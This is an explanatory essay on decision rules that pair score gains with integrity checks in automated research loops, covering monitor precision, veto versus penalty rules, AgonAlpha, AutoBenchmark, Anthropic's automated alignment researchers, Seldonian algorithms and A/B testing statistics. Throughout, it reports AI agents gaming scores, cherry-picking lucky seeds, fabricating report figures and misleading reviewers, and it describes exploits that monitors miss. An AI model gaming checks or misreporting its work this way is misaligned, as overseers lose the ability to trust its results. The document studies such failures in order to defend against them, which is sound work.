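With the summary, nine of the ten runs that Gemini flagged under the definition by effect were exploits, a precision of 90%. But about a quarter of all the runs tested contained an exploit attempt. If only 2% had, the same error rates would give a precision of about 37%.

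Gemini failed to detect an exploit that neither the instructions nor the rules mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four orders can add two orders from another batch and complete those correctly. Its score then rises from 2/4 to 4/6, although it has made no further progress on the task. Gemini flagged none of five such runs, and none of 25 more in a replication. It usually described the extra orders accurately but did not treat them as manipulation, even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect.

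The Llama monitor, given the full log and told to look for the two known exploits, flagged all 25 exploit cases and none of 25 similar honest failures. However, every explanation it gave falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked the explanation would probably have dismissed a correct alarm.

Kezendirane also used 300 runs by a still smaller agent to test whether false alarms were specific to failure. The Llama monitor, given the summary and the list of known exploits, flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes, so its false alarms were mostly not specific to failure. All these results come from one artificial task with small agents, and only one of the monitors was a more capable model.

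### Checking only results that improved the score

Mistaking an honest failure for cheating matters less in a search loop, because most failures do not raise the score and the loop would discard them anyway. In the 300-run test, 160 of the 162 honest failures had a visible score below their real progress, usually because the agent had done work without marking it complete.

Precision also improves when the loop checks only candidates that beat the incumbent. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and that all 20 raise the score but only one in ten honest candidates does. The check then examines 20 exploits and 98 honest candidates. With 95% recall and 5% false alarms, it flags 19 exploits and about 5 honest candidates, so its precision is 79%, compared with 28% when it checks all 1,000. If only half of the exploits raise the score, precision is 66%.

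This gain depends on exploits being more common among improved results than among the rest, which is not always true. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for gaming in agents' runs on a set of graded tasks. Claude Sonnet gamed 20% of the tasks it passed and 10.9% of those it failed, while the other models gamed a larger share of the tasks they failed than of those they passed. Passing a task is not the same as beating an incumbent, but the result suggests that operators should measure how common exploits are among their own proposer's improved candidates.

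Some honest failures raise the score. For example, an agent may record wrong quantities, mark every order complete and get 100%. Kezendirane counts a flag on such a run as a false alarm, since the agent did not manipulate anything. But a two-part rule should usually still reject the run, because its score does not measure what it should. The distinction matters to someone who uses the flags to estimate how often a model cheats.

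The remaining harmful error is flagging a genuine improvement. The closest measure of this in these experiments is the false-alarm rate on honest successes, which was 35% for the Llama monitor in the larger test. Gemini flagged none of the nine honest successes it judged, but with so few cases, its true rate could be as high as 30%.

### Exploits missing from the tests

A test measures recall only on the exploits it contains, which may differ from those that occur in a loop. The planted exploits in HackBench follow a list of eight known types. They could be easier to find than natural ones, because another model wrote them and they may not fit the agent's other work. They could also be harder to find, because they were written to be covert. The sandbagging cases in the tests by Hall and Thompson are also mostly artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed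 those instructions from its recorded reasoning.

Labels can also be wrong, because they often come from other language models. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to decide which of 1,258 runs were reward hacking. To test these labels, it had a third model from a different family judge every run again. The third model agreed with the first two on 96.4% and 93.5% of runs. This agreement makes it unlikely that the labels reflect one judge's quirks, but all three models could still make the same mistakes.

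A check's measured recall leaves out any exploits that all the labellers miss. Suppose a set of runs contains 100 exploits, the labellers find 80, and a check catches 76 of those 80. Its measured recall is 95%, but if it also misses the other 20, its true recall is 76%. If it catches some of those 20, they count as false alarms.

GPT-5.6 Sol screened runs for HackBench's natural exploits before people audited them, so the benchmark could not include any exploit that the model overlooked. If Gemini had supplied the labels in the order-matching task, the runs with extra orders would have counted as honest, and Gemini's measured recall would have been too high. Kezendirane could measure the failure only because the runs were scripted and the exploit was known in advance.

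## Ways to combine the score and the check in one rule

Two rules can use the same score and integrity verdict but lead to different decisions because they treat an unfavourable verdict differently. A rule can reject the experiment however large the gain, reduce the gain by some amount before deciding, or only delay the decision.

### The strict form

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, describe a research agent that searches for mathematical records. It accepts a result *x* only if

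*V*(*x*) = 1 and Δ(*x*) ≥ δ

In one task, the agent had to fit 34 regular pentagons with side length 1 into the smallest possible equilateral triangle. The result *x* is a list of the pentagons' positions and orientations. *V*(*x*) is 1 if a separate program, the verifier, finds that every pentagon lies inside the triangle and none overlap, and 0 otherwise. The gain Δ(*x*) is *b* − *f*(*x*), where *b* is the published record and *f*(*x*) is the side length of the triangle that the arrangement needs. The gain floor is δ.

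The published arrangement needed a side of about 12.9814, and Épi found one that needs 12.9756, a gain of 0.0058, or 0.0445%. With a gain this small, the details of *V* matter. A verifier that works with rounded coordinates has to tolerate tiny overlaps, but if it tolerated overlaps of a thousandth of a side length, an agent could get the same gain by pushing the published pentagons slightly closer together, without finding a better arrangement. Huang and colleagues therefore fix the tolerances and the gain floor before the search begins.

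The floor here excludes differences that come from rounding in published values or from routine post-processing. It does not guard against luck, because a given arrangement has the same side length every time. If the objective is a whole number, a floor of 1 lets every real improvement count.

Épi also has a second language model that reviews the research, but it only advises the agent on what the evidence supports. The verifier and the gain floor determine what counts as a record. In a lighter version for writing optimization programs, Huang and colleagues kept the verifier but turned off the reviewer because its benefit on short tasks didn't justify the overhead.

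A program can determine almost without error whether two pentagons overlap. Most search loops have to work with less certain verdicts, so other ways of using those verdicts are worth considering.

### The alternatives

In the table, *I* is an integrity score from 0 (clearly invalid) to 1 (clearly valid), and λ is the largest penalty the rule can impose.

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Veto | Accept if *V* = 1 and Δ ≥ δ |
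| Weighted sum | Accept if Δ − λ(1 − *I*) ≥ δ |
| Reset | If *V* = 0, set Δ to 0; then accept if Δ ≥ δ |
| Valid first, score second | Among candidates with *V* = 1, choose the one with the largest Δ |
| Cheap checks first | Run the checks in order of cost and stop at the first failure |
| Third outcome | Accept if *I* is high, discard if it is low, otherwise test again |

A weighted sum increases the penalty as the integrity score falls. If λ is 10 points, a candidate with an integrity score of 0.4 loses 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 points, and its remaining gain must exceed the gain floor.

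For a single decision that requires a positive minimum gain, resetting the gain to zero when the integrity check fails has the same effect as a veto. The two differ when the score also guides the search, because an edit that fails the check is then rated no worse than an honest edit that fails to improve the score. The reset must apply to the gain, not the score. Autoresearch minimizes its score, so resetting it to zero bits per byte would make a rejected edit rank as the best ever.

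Ranking valid candidates first helps when a loop has to choose one of many to build on. If none is valid, a simple sort would still put an invalid one at the top, so the rule must be able to return nothing.

When a candidate has to pass every check, their order affects only the cost. Suppose one check costs $1 and rejects 30% of candidates, and another costs $50 and rejects 40% of the candidates it tests. Running the cheap one first costs $36 per candidate on average, compared with $50.60 the other way round.

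A rule with a third outcome might work like this:

```
if gain < floor:               discard
else if integrity is low:      discard
else if integrity is high:     accept
else:                          run another test, then decide
```

It needs a default for cases that the extra test cannot settle. The loop should also keep the old incumbent while it waits.

### The argument for a veto

The case for a veto over a weighted sum rests on three premises:

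1. An invalid result has no value to the loop, however high its score.
2. An exploit can raise the score by enough to outweigh any fixed penalty.
3. The verdict is informative, meaning that the check flags invalid results more often than valid ones.

If all three are true, a high enough score in a weighted sum will sometimes outweigh the check's flag, and the rule will keep a worthless result, whereas a veto rejects every flagged result.

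The objection to the first premise is that validity can be a matter of degree. Suppose an agent improves some training code by 3 points, then reports the luckiest of several seeds and claims 5. A veto would discard a real improvement. A weighted sum would also handle this case badly, because λ doesn't depend on how much the agent inflated the score. When a result is partly valid, it is therefore better to correct the score than to trade it against a penalty. Here, rerunning the code with fresh seeds would give an estimate close to 3, which the loop can compare with the gain floor.

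The second premise depends on the range of the score. If the incumbent has an accuracy of 70%, no candidate can gain more than 30 points, so a penalty of 30 points is enough to cancel any gain. A penalty that large works as a veto. A weighted sum differs from a veto only when some gains can outweigh the penalty. Those are the largest gains, where METR found it worthwhile to start looking for cheating. When the score has no limit, as when gpt-5.5 entered minus infinity in Saponati's experiment, no fixed penalty is large enough to cancel every gain.

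Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) add in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that choosing a good penalty weight takes expert knowledge or extra data analysis, and that even a sensible penalty may not work when data are limited. They simulated a learning algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. Its objective penalized dangerously low blood sugar, yet the algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common.

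Against the third premise, a critic can point out that checks make mistakes and that a veto makes every false alarm final. Whether this matters depends on the precision of the check and on the cost of each error. If a false accept costs *L* and losing a real improvement costs *g*, discarding a flagged candidate is better on average when

*L* / *g* > (1 − precision) / precision

In the earlier example where the loop checked only candidates that beat the incumbent, precision was 79%. At that precision, a veto is worthwhile if a false accept does more than about a quarter as much harm as losing a real improvement. If the false-alarm rate were 35%, as it was for Kezendirane's Llama monitor on honest successes, instead of 5%, precision would fall to 36% and a false accept would have to do more than 1.8 times as much harm as losing a real improvement.

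Adding a third outcome, retesting, addresses this objection better than a weighted sum does. A large gain is a good reason to retest a flagged candidate but not to ignore the flag, because exploits also produce large gains.

### AgonAlpha: a veto only for what the reviewer can prove

*AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for alphas, formulas for choosing which stocks to buy and sell. An outside platform, WorldQuant BRAIN, tests and scores each formula on US stock data from 2019 to 2023. The system's agents cannot change the platform, but they write the reports on their results, and those reports can be wrong.

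In each round, a proposer writes and tests 16 formulas, repeatedly eliminating half and revising the survivors. It then freezes a report with the hypothesis, the winning formula, the platform's results and an economic explanation. A reviewer starts in a fresh session, and its only task is to find grounds for rejection. It may rerun any test, and because the platform always returns the same result for the same formula and settings, it can prove that a reported number is false. This ability matters more than using a different model for the reviewer, and in one of the five deployments both roles used GPT-5.6 Sol.

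The search then assigns the report a reward:

- 0 if the reviewer verifies a fabrication;
- otherwise, 10 times the score's percentile rank among the completed reports.

Fabrication includes invented results, a formula that does not match the platform's record, and the use of information from the future. The reviewer's other findings, such as unexplained constants or a formula whose best year was more than five times as good as its worst, are warnings that do not change the reward. Because the reward depends on rank, even a very high score cannot earn more than 10.

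Ye and colleagues made one check mandatory. The reviewer used to only warn about near-duplicate formulas, but now the proposer has to remove them before ranking the candidates.

In a run with 24 reports, the reviewer gave two a zero and attached warnings to eleven others. Neither zero involved a false main score. One went to a report that described an operator in its formula as returning the residual of a regression, when it returned the slope. The system still submitted this formula to the platform, since the zero affected only the search.

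The other report contained secondary figures, such as the largest loss, copied from different candidates. Its formula also failed several of the platform's requirements. But a zero reward does not remove a report from the search, and the system continued to build on this one. Two generations later, that branch produced the highest-scoring formula in the project. It is unclear whether the flawed report contributed to that formula, but a rule that deleted the branch would have prevented this line of work.

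The five deployments submitted 60 formulas, and the platform gave 17 of them its top grade. All five deployments used a reviewer, so these results do not show how much the review helped.

### AutoBenchmark: the hardest test that passes every judge

AutoBenchmark, which Li and colleagues present alongside HackBench, ranks candidates by validity first and score second. An agent writes a benchmark of ten tasks for other research agents and tries to make it difficult. The primary metric is the average score of a model that attempts the tasks, and lower is better. The agent can easily exploit this metric by writing tasks that nobody can solve.

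Each version has to pass three tests before any model attempts it:

1. A program checks the files without running them and confirms that the agent has not altered protected parts of the scorer.
2. From the second version on, a language-model judge examines what has changed. It asks whether an independent author would have made each change without seeing how earlier models answered.
3. The system runs the agent's own reference solution, which must score at least 0.9 out of 1. This shows that the tasks can be solved.

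A version that fails one of these tests goes to a new session for repair, with up to ten submissions per round. This order also saves money, because each attempt at a task can take up to 24 hours.

Models then attempt the tasks, and five judges assess whether the benchmark measures what it claims to and whether it is correct, feasible, useful, and good overall. The next version starts from the lowest-scoring version that has passed all five.

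One run produced a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' criticisms. The solver scored 47.4 out of 100 on the fifth version, its lowest score so far, but that version failed on feasibility. The loop went back to the third version and reached 43.5 at the eighth, which passed every judge. In another run, the solver scored 100 on each of the first three versions, so only the judges' verdicts could distinguish them.

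Li and colleagues also tested the selected versions on models whose scores the agent never saw. On the peer-review benchmark, one of these models scored 39.1, so the tasks were hard for at least one model outside the loop. Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 65.9.

The five judges are not fully independent. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, served as all five, and it also wrote the benchmarks, attempted them and graded the answers, so a misunderstanding could affect every step. The rule also sets no minimum size for the gain. Each score comes from a single attempt at each of ten tasks, so the difference between 47.4 and 43.5 could easily be luck.

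### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) combines several of these forms. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to stop one kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or making unsupported claims. For each behaviour, five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours and share their results.

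Monitors review each method before training. The agent first writes a short paper describing its method, and the system freezes the paper so that the agent cannot change the explanation after seeing the result. One monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data, learns from a stronger model's answers or has a larger model generate its data. Another rejects code that differs materially from the paper. The evaluator scores only the exact code that was approved.

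The evaluator then measures the trained model on three to five hill-climbing benchmarks, which are the ones the agents try to improve. The agents know the names of these benchmarks but never see the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the three gaps scores 0, although its ordinary average is 60%. This works like a veto inside the score, but a little luck on one benchmark can make a large difference. If the last share were 1% instead of 0%, the score would be 20%.

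A separate set of three capability tests covers general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. These tests serve as guardrail metrics, which are secondary measures that should not get worse. The evaluator disqualifies a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies entirely below the original model's.

Because each test has only 200 to 300 questions, a method must lose roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. All ten methods that Chen and colleagues report passed, although instruction-following got worse in every one and fell by 9.5 to 12 points in five. They acknowledge that the test rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

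They choose a final method from the leaders on the hill-climbing benchmarks, picking the one that does best on a held-out benchmark the agents never knew about. Because this choice uses the held-out scores, they treat Petri as the final test. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents conversations that may provoke the bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

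After each run, another monitor checked the agents' full records for cheating. A model rated each part of a record from 1 (no suspicion) to 5 (a cheat the agent carried out), and the highest rating became the record's rating. Claude Opus 4.8 then fully reviewed every record rated 4 or 5. This review matters because long records have many chances to trigger a false alarm. If the first model wrongly gave a 4 or 5 to 1% of parts, it would flag about 39% of honest records with 50 parts.

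The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance. Code review is unlikely to stop this, because the code is legitimate and the problem is the number of attempts. Ten agents created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer. Some agents did more than one of these things.

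Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a final method. But the system may not have removed all of them during the search, because the monitor read the records only after each run, by which time other agents could already have built on the shared results. The 2.4% counts only cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

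### Seldonian algorithms: no solution without evidence of safety

Anthropic's capability test passes a method unless the data show that it does harm. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, pass a solution only if the data show that it is safe. They have to satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

Here *D* is the data, *a* is the algorithm and *a*(*D*) is the solution it returns. The function *g* measures the behaviour the user wants to prevent, and a value above zero means there is too much of it. The user sets α, the highest acceptable probability of a bad solution.

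The algorithm uses statistical tests to check whether there is enough evidence that a solution is safe. If there isn't, it returns "No Solution Found" or keeps the existing solution. The user doesn't have to decide how many points of performance a harmful outcome is worth.

In the insulin simulation, *g* measured how much more low blood sugar a new treatment caused than the existing one. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose a treatment that caused more. It could find improvements with three to six months of simulated data.

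With less data, a Seldonian algorithm therefore makes fewer changes, whereas Anthropic's test lets more harmful changes through when it has fewer questions. To apply the Seldonian approach to a guardrail metric, an operator can require evidence that any loss is smaller than a set limit.

The guarantee covers only behaviour the user has defined in advance. It also assumes the data are genuine, so an agent that could alter the blood-sugar records could get a harmful treatment approved.

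### Where to spend costly checks

Sometimes a thorough check takes too many resources to run on every result. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to ration such checks in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at each problem and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. Every attempt gets a test that uses few resources but that the model can game. Only a fixed share of the attempts that pass then get a thorough test.

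Their training method compares attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If *k* of *K* attempts pass and the rest fail, the strength with which training reinforces each pass is

√[(*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*K* · *k*)]

With 16 attempts, this value is 3.75 if only one passes, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if 15 pass. An undetected exploit therefore has the most influence when few other attempts pass. The rule checks the groups with the fewest passes first and continues until the budget runs out.

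Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model learning to solve programming problems. About a quarter of its attempts were exploits at the start, and the budget allowed the thorough test to check a third of passing attempts. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first reduced exploits to nearly zero within about ten training steps. Exploits rose to 36–52% of attempts when the system chose groups at random under the same penalty and budget rule. Random selection also used about twice as many checks, because exploits kept passing the less thorough test and the budget grew with the number of passing attempts.

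The result also depended on the reward an exploit received after the thorough test caught it. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. If all the passes in a group were exploits and were reset to 0.5 when caught, every attempt in the group would have the same reward. The model would then learn nothing from that group, while undetected exploits elsewhere would still earn 3.5. Reducing the reward only partly, for example to 2, would still reinforce the exploit. Li and colleagues instead gave caught exploits −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, so training makes the exploit less likely.

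When the system checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, exploits ended at 46% of attempts with the reset and 0.04% with the reflected penalty. Even with the penalty, exploits remained at 40% and 45% in two runs when the thorough test could check only 10% of passing attempts, but checking 20% was enough to suppress them.

These experiments used small models and short training runs, under the assumption that the thorough test was reliable. If that test missed some exploits, the penalty would push the model towards them.

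The choice is simpler in a search loop that only keeps or discards results. Checks that take a lot of time or compute should be run only on candidates that the loop is about to accept. If one candidate in ten beats the incumbent, this takes a tenth as many checks as checking every candidate, and the loop never keeps an unchecked result.

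## Calculating false accepts and false rejects

A two-part rule accepts a bad candidate only if the candidate passes both parts. "Bad" here means invalid, or no better than the incumbent. The chance of a false accept is

P(accept | bad) = P(passes metric | bad) × P(passes check | bad and passed metric)

If 5% of bad candidates pass the metric test, and 10% of those also pass the check, the loop keeps 0.5% of bad candidates.

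The second factor can be much higher than a check's published miss rate, because developers usually measure that rate on test exploits whether or not they raised the score. Suppose that 80 of 100 exploits are crude and 20 are subtle, and that a check misses 5% of the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Its published miss rate is then 16%. But if only a quarter of the crude exploits raise the score and all the subtle ones do, 20 of each reach the check. It misses 1 crude exploit and 12 subtle ones, or about 33% of the 40.

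The two parts can also share a weakness, as when a check reruns the same faulty scorer.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often eight language models made the same mistakes when judging answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If all eight had made independent errors at that rate, at least six would have accepted a given wrong answer about 15% of the time. The actual rate was a third.

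Adding judge calls helps only if it raises the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances. On the mathematics problems, using the majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%, in relative terms, so the extra calls did not help. On graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 25% and increased the acceptance of correct answers by 7%.

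### A worked example

Suppose a loop tests 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real improvements, 900 are honest failures and 50 are exploits. The metric test passes 80% of the real improvements, 5% of the failures and all the exploits. An integrity check then stops 90% of the exploits and 5% of the honest results. Finally, the loop reruns the remaining candidates with new random seeds and new test items. The rerun passes 80% of the real improvements, 5% of the lucky failures and all the remaining exploits.

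| | Real improvements | Honest failures | Exploits | Total | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50 | 900 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| After the metric test | 40 | 45 | 50 | 135 | 30% |
| After the integrity check | 38 | 42.8 | 5 | 85.8 | 44% |
| After the rerun | 30.4 | 2.1 | 5 | 37.5 | 81% |

The check removes exploits and the rerun removes luck. Dividing the pass rate for real improvements by the pass rate for each kind of bad candidate shows how well each test separates them:

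| Test | Real improvements compared with honest failures | Real improvements compared with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Metric test | 16 | 0.8 |
| Integrity check | 1 | 9.5 |
| Rerun | 16 | 0.8 |

A ratio of 1 means the test does not help distinguish real improvements from exploits. At 0.8, the rerun slightly lowers the proportion of real improvements to exploits, because it rejects some real improvements and no exploits. Using only the rerun after the metric test would leave 84 candidates, 38% of them real, so neither the integrity check nor the rerun can replace the other.

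The ratios also show that improving the integrity check would help more than a second rerun. After the first rerun, 5 of the 7.1 remaining bad candidates are exploits. A second rerun would raise the share of accepted candidates that are real improvements only from 81% to 83%, and it would reject another six real improvements. An integrity check that stopped 99% of exploits instead of 90% would raise that share to 92% without rejecting any more real improvements.

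Each test rejects some real improvements. Only 61% (80% × 95% × 80%) pass all three, so the loop discards about 20 of the original 50.

The rerun works this well only if its chance errors are independent of those in the original run. If it used the same test items, more of the lucky failures would pass again. If 40% of them passed instead of 5%, the real share would be 58%. The 5% pass rate in the metric test may also be too low. In the earlier experiment with a renamed variable, a comparison of single runs accepted the useless edit in 8 of 20 attempts.

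### Why a 5% test can be wrong half the time

Even without the exploits, 45 of the 85 candidates that pass the metric test (53%) would be failures that passed by chance, although the test passes only 5% of failures. This happens because good candidates are rare, which is also why an integrity check can have low precision. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) show in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that the problem is worse when a test has low power, meaning a low chance of passing a real improvement.

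One example is a published A/B test, an experiment that randomly shows some visitors a new version of a web page. Of the 82 visitors who saw the old version, 3 bought something or signed up, compared with 12 of the 75 who saw the new one. The reported improvement was 337%, with a p-value of 0.009, but the test was so small that its power was only about 3%. Even if a third of the ideas that companies test work, 63% of the significant results from tests with such low power would be false.

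Low success rates are normal. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that, in the two divisions that run most of the company's tests, about 12% of experiments find an improvement. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from another testing platform. That analysis estimated that about 70% of the tested changes had no effect and that 18% to 25% of significant results were false. The 5% success rate in the worked example is lower than the rates in these two sources, but Hu and Tang found rates from 4% to 39% for rewritten instructions after the first round.

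Research on button shapes is a real example of both luck and invalid measurement. A 2023 marketing paper reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three websites, each time with over two thousand times as many users. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

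Another study in the same marketing paper was meant to show two advertisements equally often, but one appeared 83,331 times and the other 65,495 times. A split this uneven is practically impossible by chance. The advertising platform chose who saw each version, so the two audiences were not comparable. A larger study on the same platform would probably have had the same fault, but counting the views was enough to reveal it.

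### Spotify's decision rule

Spotify uses a rule with several parts to decide whether to release a product change after an A/B test. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe four kinds of metric:

- **Success metrics** should improve. An example is the number of minutes of music that people play.
- **Guardrail metrics** must not get worse by more than a set margin. A change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail.
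- **Deterioration metrics** should show no significant harm. They include all the success and guardrail metrics, plus others such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- **Quality metrics** test whether the experiment itself was valid, for example whether the two groups have the intended sizes.

Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes, no metric significantly deteriorates, and no quality test finds a significant problem. The success metrics correspond to the performance gain in a two-part rule, and the quality tests correspond to the integrity check.

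Like a Seldonian algorithm, a guardrail requires evidence that any harm is within the limit. Deterioration and quality tests, like Anthropic's capability test, pass unless the data show a problem. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is less rigorous, but accept it because experimenters then don't have to choose a margin for every metric.

### Why guardrails need more power

Each success metric gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total chance at 5%, Spotify divides the significance level among the success metrics, so with two metrics, each test uses 2.5%.

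Guardrails need no such division, because all of them must pass. If each guardrail is tested at 5%, a change that harms podcast listening by more than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing the podcast test, and further guardrails cannot raise its chance of release.

Schultzberg also argues that if a guardrail passes by mistake but a success metric has truly improved, releasing the change is still correct. This claim is too strong, because the rule should reject a change that damages a guardrail. The 5% limit holds without this argument.

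More guardrails make it harder for a good change to pass. If five independent guardrail tests each have 80% power, a good change passes all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. With ten tests, it passes them all 11% of the time.

The solution is to give each test more power, usually by collecting more data. If β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change and *G* is the number of guardrails, each success and guardrail test may miss with a probability of at most

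β / (*G* + 1)

The extra 1 is for the success metrics, of which only one has to pass. The chance that at least one of the *G* + 1 requirements fails is no more than the sum of their individual chances of failing, so the total stays within β even if the metrics are correlated. With β at 20% and five guardrails, each test can have a miss rate of at most 3.3%, which means it needs 96.7% power. For a guardrail tested at the 5% level, 96.7% power requires about twice as many users as 80% power.

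Deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change through false alarms. If α₋ is the total chance of such a false alarm, the allowance for each success and guardrail test becomes

(β − α₋) / [(1 − α₋)(*G* + 1)]

The false alarm rate must be below β, or no amount of data can achieve the intended power. With α₋ at 5% in the same example, each test may miss only 2.6% of the time. Spotify also divides α₋ among all the deterioration and quality tests.

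Schultzberg and colleagues tested a slightly refined version of this correction in 100,000 simulated experiments per setting. Each had five success metrics, five guardrails, two additional deterioration metrics and two quality tests. The aim was to release at most 5% of changes that had no effect and at least 80% of good changes. With all metrics independent, the results were:

| Design | Changes with no effect released | Good changes released |
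|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.7% | 25.5% |
| Stricter significance levels only | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Spotify's correction | 4.2% | 85.9% |

The uncorrected design kept false releases below 5% only because its weak guardrail tests blocked most changes, good or bad. When the guardrails were strongly correlated with one another, they blocked fewer changes, and the uncorrected design released 11.3% of the changes that had no effect. With Spotify's correction, the design released 4.5% of the changes with no effect in that setting and 95.2% of the good ones.

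Leaving guardrails out when dividing the significance level may matter less in practice than giving them enough power. Schultzberg's 2026 paper applied different rules to 1,296 Spotify experiments, which typically had two success metrics and four guardrails. Dividing the significance level among all the metrics allowed 22.7% of the changes to ship, compared with 23.1% when it was divided among the success metrics alone.

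The same arithmetic applies to a search loop with several integrity checks. If five independent checks each pass 95% of honest results, only 77% of honest results pass all five. For 95% of honest results to pass all five, each check can wrongly reject only about 1% of them.

### The effect of many tries

A false-accept rate of 0.5% per try looks small, but over 500 independent tries the chance of at least one false accept is

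1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92%

The expected number is 2.5, unless the loop spreads an error budget over the run.

The same problem limits resampling, in which a language model generates answers to a task until one passes a test. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this on programming tasks, using a basic set of tests to accept programs and a much larger set to check whether they were correct. More tries raised the chance that some program would pass, but could not raise the chance that a passing program was correct.

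Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single task. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. If the tries are independent, the chance of ending with a correct answer within *N* tries is

(*a* / *s*) · [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

As the number of tries *N* grows, the chance of success approaches *a*/*s*, the share of passing answers that are correct. Suppose that 10% of attempts are correct, and that the test passes every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Then *a*, the share of attempts that are correct and pass, is 10%, and *s*, the share that pass, is 14.5%. The chance of success is 10% with one try and 55% with ten, but it can never exceed 69%. The chance of ending with a wrong answer is 4.5% with one try and rises towards 31% as *N* grows.

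Over a set of tasks, the share of wrong answers among those that pass also rises with each try. Easy tasks tend to pass early, which leaves mostly hard ones, on which the model is usually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two types of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the set and the model solves them 87% of the time, but it solves the hard ones only 13% of the time. The test passes all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following results for every 100 tasks:

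| Try | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two tries, even if further tries are free. In the experiments with real programs, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models. If the harm is large enough, it is best not to try at all.

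*Mining or Synthesis?*, a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, reaches a similar conclusion from the pass rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers tasks on which only one attempt in *N* passes. If the test passes every correct answer and a share ε of the wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are wrong is

(*N* − 1) · ε / (1 − ε)

If ε is 1%, about 9% of passing answers are wrong when one attempt in 10 passes, and about half are wrong when one in 50 passes. When only one in 100 passes, the test's errors alone can account for every pass.

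The term "false positive rate" can be confusing because it can mean either the share of passing programs that are wrong or the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that the first is higher for weaker models. Iyengar found that the second is higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weaker model is correct 10% of the time, the stronger one is correct 90% of the time, and all correct programs pass, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the stronger model's. An operator who switches to a stronger proposer should therefore measure the check's error rate again, even if the results improve overall.

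Unlike resampling, a search loop continues after an acceptance, but it can also run out of easy improvements. Suppose that later in the search only 10 of 1,000 candidates are real improvements, while 940 are honest failures and 50 are exploits. If the three tests from the worked example are still as accurate, about 13 candidates pass and only 46% of them are real improvements, compared with 81% before.

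### Choosing a threshold from the costs

How sure a loop should be before it accepts a candidate depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the probability that the candidate is valid and better, given all the evidence. Let C_FA be the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) · C_FA, and rejecting has an expected cost of *q* · C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

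*q* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the loop should accept any candidate that is more likely than not to be a real improvement. If a false accept is four times as harmful as a false reject, the probability of a real improvement should be above 80%. For a false accept that is 99 times as harmful, it should be above 99%.

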